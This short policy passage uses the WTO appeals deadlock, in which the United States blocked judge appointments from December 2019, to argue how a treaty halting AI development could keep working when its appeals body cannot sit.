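The World Trade Organization shows how a party can attack an automatic system through its appeals process. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. The WTO then made rulings binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. This default was even stronger than a reverse majority, and it worked for more than two decades. But appointing appeal judges still required every member's consent, and the United States began blocking appointments, accusing the judges of exceeding their authority. From December 2019,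 the appeals body had too few judges to hear new cases, so a losing country could suspend a ruling by appealing it.

A halt treaty would have to specify what happens if its appeals body cannot sit. The accused party has a reason to block appointments if the halt lapses in that case, and the accuser has one if it continues. The treaty could appoint substitute judges in advance and keep existing judges in office until someone replaces them. Alternatively, when the judges cannot rule, a provisional halt could end after 30 days unless the second test confirms the first. The developer could then try to obstruct the second test, so the treaty would have to count refusing access to it as confirmation.
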